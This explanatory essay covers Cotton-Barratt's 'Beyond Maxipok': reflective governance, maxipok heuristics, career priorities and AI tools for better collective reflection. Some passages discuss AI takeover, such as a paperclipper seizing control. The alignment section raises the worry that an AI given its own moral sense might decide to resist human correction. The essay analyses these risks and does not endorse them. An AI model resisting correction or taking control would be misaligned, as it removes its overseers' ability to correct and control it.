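The dictatorship is a harder case because, unlike the immortal dictator in *Beyond Existential Risk*, it might reflect sincerely. It might welcome moral arguments and still go wrong, perhaps because nobody dares to tell the ruler something important. It would approve of each step it took, just as a good process would. The definition depends on where a process ends up, so neither the dictatorship nor outside observers could easily tell which basin it was in.

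The argument for stability also applies to these cases. A paperclipper would select successors that are competent and care about paperclips, for the same reason that a good process would select good successors. Advanced AI might make this easy. MacAskill and Assadi note that digital agents could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and reload the originals to check that their goals hadn't changed.

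A reader of their paper doubted that even this would fix an agent's values permanently. An AI system that kept learning might understand its own concepts differently over time, and so pursue something new while its goals were nominally the same. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, which might eventually give others a chance to escape their control. If the reader is right, the bad basins are less permanent than Cotton-Barratt thinks, but the same drift could also take the world out of the good basin.

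### Missing and surplus ingredients

We don't know exactly what good reflective governance requires, so we could aim for it and commit ourselves to something flawed. Cotton-Barratt worries more about leaving something out at the start than about putting too much in, because a good reflective process can work out which of its founding principles matter and drop the others. Suppose a society's founding principles include a pointless ban on gambling but no concern for animals. It can repeal the ban once someone questions its purpose, but it may never collect the evidence that would lead it to care about animals.

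In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, he sees the same danger in trying to give AI systems a starting point for moral reflection. People might fail to point a system towards some important part of what they value, though he thinks supplying a lot of writing and conversation about values would help.

Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for ingredients that could be "cancerous", distorting an otherwise good process from inside. For example, a founding rule that nobody may question a certain scripture would block the reflection that might have removed the rule. A good process can sometimes add missing ingredients as well as remove surplus ones, if its members are curious and listen to outsiders. The most dangerous gaps are therefore in the ability to reflect, or in values so basic that nothing else would lead people to them.

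A world that has moved closer to the basin isn't necessarily safer, because having only some of the ingredients may be worse than having none. In the discussion of the 2021 post, a reader suggested that people who became more altruistic without becoming more truth-seeking might take on higher-stakes work and make more harmful mistakes. Cotton-Barratt said he had been thinking of something like this.

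### Whether there is time to wait

For these reasons Cotton-Barratt thinks it would be premature to try to enter the basin within the planning horizon. He would rather change background conditions now, so that people are more likely to steer towards it later, before the foresight horizon. He is also sceptical of most other attempts to achieve something permanent, because they may leave us unable to reconsider. We might be able to rule out certain risks forever without committing to any direction, but he guesses that this will usually be no better than working to reduce those risks.

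This advice is easier to accept if we have centuries to follow it, but the essay acknowledges that both horizons might come much closer in calendar time if technological change accelerates, as it could with advanced AI. After reviewing some of the best-known forecasts, Toby Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. At the near end of that range, AGI would arrive well within the planning horizon. MacAskill and Assadi describe how a short-lived advantage could become permanent if a dictator secures ten years of power, uses them to gain another twenty, and develops AGI during those twenty.

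Whether waiting is still wise depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that an attempt to enter the basin now would succeed, q the chance that a better-informed attempt later would succeed, and r the chance that a bad process takes permanent control in the meantime. If we get only one attempt, waiting is better when

(1 − r)q > p

If p is 20% and q is 60%, we should wait unless r is more than two-thirds. Short timelines make r larger and, if people have less time to learn what the basin requires, q smaller, though AI might speed up that learning. The advice is therefore still useful as a warning against committing to something we don't understand, but we can't use it to decide how many years to wait.

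*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests what to do if time is short. Humanity might eventually choose to hand control to a single AI system. Cotton-Barratt wants the world to enter a basin of reflection before then, rather than by accident at the moment of the hand-over. This gives the people who control the hand-over a reason to slow it down. Short timelines are not certain, however, and over most of Ord's range there would be time to learn more before committing.

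### How much of the target maxipok already covers

On the widest reading of maxipok, permanently missing the basin is already an existential catastrophe, which would leave no need for a second target. This is clearly right if the world enters a rival basin, such as a takeover by a paperclipper, because humanity's potential is then lost at a definite time. It is less clear for a world that muddles along, avoiding every disaster but never becoming good at deciding what to do. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted in 2015 that Bostrom compares us with the best we could achieve, so that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They thought this was an unnatural way to talk. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, we wouldn't normally call the next few billion years a catastrophe. A muddling world also keeps some chance of improving, so there may be no moment at which its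 loss becomes permanent.

The practical question is how such worlds usually turn out. Suppose that at the foresight horizon the world is in the catastrophe basin, in good reflective governance, or still undecided. Let g be the probability of good reflective governance, u the probability that the world is undecided, and h the chance that an undecided world later becomes great. If a great future is worth 100 and everything else nothing, expected value is

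100(g + hu)

Moving one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to undecided adds h to this value. Moving a point from undecided to good reflective governance adds 1 − h. If 90% of undecided worlds get there on their own, the first change is worth nine times as much as the second, and maxipok needs little added to it. If only 10% do, the ratio is reversed. Cotton-Barratt gives no estimate of h. His claim that great futures almost never come about by chance suggests that h is low unless undecided worlds tend to become more reflective over time.

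Even if the two targets ranked every outcome in the same order, they could still lead people to act differently. Commenting on MacAskill and Assadi's work, Cotton-Barratt said that maxipok is a heuristic, so we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might use. He contrasts it with "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly all impartial consequentialists should take maxipok as their guiding principle. While roughly accepting Dichotomy, he had already argued against strong maxipok because other heuristics might be more effective.

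Greaves makes the related point that narrowing a broad definition to the cases that seem most important can help focus attention on them. People who set out to prevent catastrophe tend to list things that could go wrong, such as wars and pandemics, and can work through the whole list without asking how a world that survived them all would make decisions. Naming good reflective governance as a target draws attention to that question.

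A commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's work pointed out a problem with this. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on a procedure for deciding its future. Anyone who tried to set one up early would probably have to impose it on the others. Cotton-Barratt's advice to hold off committing to any particular version avoids most of this problem for now, since rivals can support better reflection without first agreeing on who will have the final say.

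## What the argument implies for choosing causes and careers

Someone who accepts that a great future needs both survival and good reflection still has to choose which to work on. To simplify the earlier comparison, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 25% chance of a great future worth 1, with every other outcome worth 0. The expected value is then 0.2. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.0025, while raising the chance of a great future given survival by one percentage point adds 0.008, about three times as much.

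*Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* points out that the huge value of surviving doesn't by itself make survival the top priority. In its example, removing every existential risk would raise expected value from 0.2 to 0.25, while guaranteeing that any surviving civilisation became great would raise it to 0.8.

The illustration leaves out cost, tractability (how much progress a given effort produces), neglectedness and the risk of backfiring. If raising the chance of greatness by one point takes more than 3.2 times the resources needed to raise the chance of survival by one point, work on survival is the better choice. When few people work on a problem, the easiest projects may still be undone, but nobody has much experience of what works. A project with a 60% chance of raising the chance of greatness by one point and a 40% chance of lowering it by one point gains a fifth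 of a point on average. That is worth 0.0016, less than a certain one-point gain in the chance of survival.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, weighs the first three of these. He thinks that improving the future we get if we survive is a larger and more neglected problem than ensuring survival, but probably a less tractable one, and he gives the two roughly similar priority. One forum commenter thought the gap in tractability was much wider, because long-term trajectories are complex, evidence is lacking, and robust interventions are hard to identify. This objection is strong against attempts to choose the values of the distant future, but weaker against building a tool to help people negotiate, because its builder can find out within a year or two whether it works. But nobody can yet measure how much improving negotiation contributes to good reflective governance.

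### What Cotton-Barratt recommends

*Beyond Maxipok* gives one paragraph of practical advice. Cotton-Barratt thinks it would obviously help if society cared more about truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action, and that technical tools that make these easier might lay important groundwork. He also wants people to study what good reflective governance could look like, because some group may one day have to make decisions about it and could choose badly by accident. For example, a government that suddenly had to negotiate the terms of a world institution would do better if someone had already compared the options.

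Taken literally, this advice covers a lot, including honest journalism and most moral education. The argument favours work that reaches the people who will have influence when important decisions become hard to reverse. In a later forum comment, Cotton-Barratt said that if power becomes concentrated, the values of those in charge will matter most. He would particularly want to know how they prefer to work out what to do, and how likely they are to seek greater wisdom if technology offers it. If power stays widely spread, habits across society matter more.

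Cotton-Barratt is sceptical about other lasting interventions, so he would be wary of projects such as a campaign to write one theory of welfare into a permanent world constitution. Even if the theory seemed right, later generations couldn't reconsider it. Some proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk* avoid this problem. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that treaties on space resources and on the rights of digital beings should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban the settlement or acquisition of resources in space. Both measures could have very long-lasting effects, but only by stopping people from settling a question too early.

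They also suggest making sure that humble and morally motivated people design any institutions that become permanent. This fits less easily with Cotton-Barratt's advice, since it accepts that something will become permanent before we understand what we need. It would still make sense if nobody could prevent or delay the lock-in.

### What to ask of AI

*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* applies the general advice to AI by listing four capabilities that Cotton-Barratt would like people to develop early. The first is automated negotiation, in which a system learns what its client wants and bargains with others on the client's behalf, perhaps over small matters at first. This could let people reach many more agreements than they have time to negotiate themselves. The second is finding wise actions, or making progress in philosophy, which may require a better understanding of how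 philosophy makes progress.

The third capability, highly truthful AI, could verify agreements in a way that both parties trust. Suppose two countries agree to limit how much computing power they use to train AI systems, but neither will let the other's inspectors into its data centres. A trustworthy AI system could inspect both countries' data centres and report only whether each had kept to the limit. The fourth capability is personal assistants that help people digest complicated information. He ranks these last because he expects companies to invest heavily in them anyway.

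Large actors such as governments are not very coherent at present, but Cotton-Barratt expects AI to make them more coherent. This could happen through a single intelligence taking control, or through many people becoming smarter and better at coordinating, with nobody in sole charge. He thinks the second path is safer because good reflection would come before any handover. The group needn't include everyone, but he would rather have a solution that 100,000 people had coordinated on than one worked out by 100.

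*‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* makes a similar case for using AI tools to make civilisation coherent enough not to destroy itself. A commenter on that post asked why such tools wouldn't instead produce a few well-coordinated factions, each wrong about something crucial and in conflict with the others. That could easily happen if the tools mostly helped people cooperate with those they already agreed with. So Cotton-Barratt's reasoning supports tools that act as neutral negotiators and trusted witnesses between rivals more than tools that make one organisation more effective.

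The rest of the post is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims we want. Most people who work on it try to align systems with humans, but Cotton-Barratt considers aligning them "with the good". If the convergent morality thesis is true, any agent with a good enough starting point should eventually reach roughly the right values, so developers could aim to build a system that is good at moral reflection and cares about doing it. His intuition is that moral reflection is simpler than human values, so this might be easier than aligning systems with humans.

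Developers would still need to give the system a starting point. They could point it towards things that humans value, much as parents do with children. Or they could point it towards the general idea of evolved social intelligence, which may have a short description because such minds are probably common. But evolved social aliens might not converge on the same morality as us. Cotton-Barratt thinks it may be fairly easy to train a system to reflect on simple moral questions, but he doesn't know how anyone could be confident that the skill would survive as the system became superintelligent. He calls relying directly on this approach "pretty shaky" and worries that it might not fail gracefully.

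He is more drawn to moral education as a backup. Developers would still make their systems corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from humans, and a system's own sense of the good would normally not affect what it did. It would matter only if the system somehow ended up in control, when it might still work out the right thing to do.

He names three barriers. Nobody knows how to do this yet, though he thinks people should invest in finding out before dismissing it. The extra work would also burden the developers of every sufficiently powerful system, although the public might support it, since science fiction has made the idea easy to grasp. He worries most that a second set of motives could undermine the first, because a system that cared about morality might decide that morality required it to resist correction.

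The last barrier involves a trade-off. Let c be the chance that humans lose control of an AI system without any moral education, d the amount that moral education adds to this chance, and m the chance that a morally educated system in control would produce a good future. If human control always leads to a good future and an uneducated system in control never does, moral education is worthwhile when

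m(c + d) > d

If d is 2%, m has to be above about 17% when c is 10%, but only above about 5% when c is 40%. This fits Cotton-Barratt's remark that the idea should appeal more to people who think aligning AI with humans is harder. The requirement falls further if, as he believes, human control doesn't guarantee a good future. He had been considering the idea for a couple of years without deciding whether it was a good one, and nobody has reliable estimates of d or m that would settle the question.

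### Later programmes and what they imply for careers

"Beyond Maxipok" gives no career advice, but several later projects take up parts of its agenda. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob argue that people should speed up AI applications for understanding the world, coordinating, and tackling specific dangers such as engineered pandemics. They think perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should already be focusing on this, and that the share could reasonably pass half once the applications become important. One reason is that many people can build tools in parallel, whereas in politics they often compete for a few influential positions.

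Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (80,000 Hours, 2025) is more cautious. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work in the area. It rates the problem as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, because the field is immature and some projects will achieve little or do harm. Qureshi acknowledges that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic and may be right.

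The main case for these tools in both articles is that they protect against catastrophe, so a follower of maxipok could accept most of the recommendations. But the two aims can still lead to different priorities. Someone who cared only about survival might choose to build a system that screens DNA orders for dangerous viruses before one that helps people think through ethical questions. Someone who also wants good reflective governance has an additional reason to build the second.

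Cotton-Barratt's argument gives researchers a reason to work on the parts of it that rest on intuition. They could study which ingredients a reflective process needs from the start and which it could discover later. They could also study whether the views of people from very different cultures converge after long reflection, and whether good reasoning is the cause if they do. Another open question is how to tell whether an AI system is reflecting well or just producing arguments that people like.

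Some people are already working on related questions. One of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 PhD fellows is trying to make reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements, precise enough to bridge disagreements between people and between someone's past and future selves. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026) argues that AI has become smarter without becoming equally wise, and that it particularly lacks metacognition, such as recognising the limits of its own knowledge or taking another perspective. In November 2026 Forethought published an essay by Stefan Torges on how long a long reflection would take, with a subtitle suggesting that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". If he is right, faster research may not shorten the reflection as much as people hope.

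An engineer could build the tools or what other developers need to build them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of past decision-making mistakes to train systems that help people avoid them, and creating tests of how well automated negotiators perform. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which Cotton-Barratt wrote with three colleagues, describes more specific products. One would use Socratic questioning to help people handle difficult situations and understand themselves better. Another would verify compliance with an agreement without revealing either side's secrets, much like the truthful witness Cotton-Barratt described two years earlier.

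An engineer who chooses this work has to consider whether someone else would have done it anyway. Qureshi expects trading firms to pay for good AI forecasts, but sees much less commercial pressure for forecasts on other subjects or for tools that help people reason about ethics. She thinks that getting even a popular product a few months sooner could matter if it let countries verify a safety agreement before dangerous systems arrived. She advises people to avoid projects that would advance dangerous capabilities or help bad actors more than good ones. This is difficult with forecasting, because a system that predicts the world very well may also be better at planning to take control of it.

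There are few established jobs, so Qureshi thinks the work suits people who can start projects and cope with ambiguity. Some funding is available. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on tools for coordination and for understanding the world. The Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* lists grants for AI projects that support truth-seeking and people's ability to judge for themselves.

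A policy specialist could try to keep important decisions open, for example by drafting the expiry clauses that MacAskill and Assadi propose, or by negotiating limits on computing power that would give people more time to deliberate before AGI. The specialist could also prepare institutions to make those decisions well, perhaps by joining a government agency or an international body and helping it adopt good decision-making tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention democratic oversight as a function that institutions need to automate well. They also warn that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power, or help humanity bind itself to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well. So it matters who gets the tools, and a legislature may need them more than the executive it is supposed to supervise.

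Policy work may also affect the order in which we solve our problems. MacAskill had assumed that people would learn to align superintelligent AI before they established reasonably good global governance. Cotton-Barratt replied that it was "up in the air" which we should aim for first. He suggested that we might use AI systems to help establish good governance, then use that governance to gain time to work slowly on the hardest parts of alignment. On that plan, someone who works on international institutions would also contribute to technical safety.

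### Maxipok as a rule to follow

A good general rule would make these choices easier, and in 2026 people disagreed over whether maxipok was still the best one available. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a precise version of maxipok, which claims that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. One important type of decision in which the best action does little to reduce existential risk would refute this claim.

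Cotton-Barratt objected that MacAskill and Assadi were attacking what he called strong maxipok, not the heuristic. He said he might never have accepted the strong claim, even when he generally believed in maxipok. Before giving up the heuristic, he would want practical guidelines for finding better actions, not just proof that they exist. He thought MacAskill and Assadi had made some useful suggestions but hadn't shown that people who pursued them would do better, on average, than people who followed maxipok.

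This is a reasonable demand. Suppose people who follow maxipok achieve 70% of the good they could do, because they can usually tell what makes a catastrophe less likely. The rule "improve the long-term future in whatever way is best" would achieve 100% if applied perfectly. But if people using it misjudged so often that they achieved only 50%, they should keep using maxipok, even though the other rule is correct by definition. Nobody has real figures for this comparison. The same demand also applies to Cotton-Barratt's own second target.

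MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", events for which the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This filter is very generous. In the opening illustration, where expected value was 0.2, a decision would pass if it changed the chance of survival by 0.08 percentage points or the chance of greatness by 0.025. With this rule, people wouldn't overlook space law or the rights of digital beings just because neither looks like a catastrophe. But they would still need another way to choose a challenge and decide which side of it to support.

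The forum reader who put a comprehensive process of reflection first offered something closer to a ranking. On that view, other work matters mostly for how it affects whether humanity gets such a process and how far it follows the results. Someone working on the rights of digital beings, for example, would care less about getting every right correct at the start than about whether people could revise them later and whether digital beings would have a say. This gives Cotton-Barratt's second target the kind of guideline he asked of others. But the ranking depends on the reader's pessimism about how much value a civilisation could achieve without such a process, and MacAskill and Assadi's doubts about Dichotomy are a reason to question that pessimism.

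Rival states can also agree on maxipok more easily than on how to decide the world's future. A rule that is slightly worse in theory might therefore be much better in practice if it lets the United States and China cooperate.

But this advantage shrinks when states have to choose a policy. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* complained that maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Some people think it is safest to stop or slow AI development, while others think it is safest to press on and solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. Two governments could accept maxipok and still take opposite sides on this. Maxipok is most useful to rivals when they already agree about what would make them safer, as they might about screening for engineered viruses. For AI, they would first need better ways to work out who is right and to check that each side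 keeps its promises. These are among the tools Cotton-Barratt wants for the sake of good reflection.
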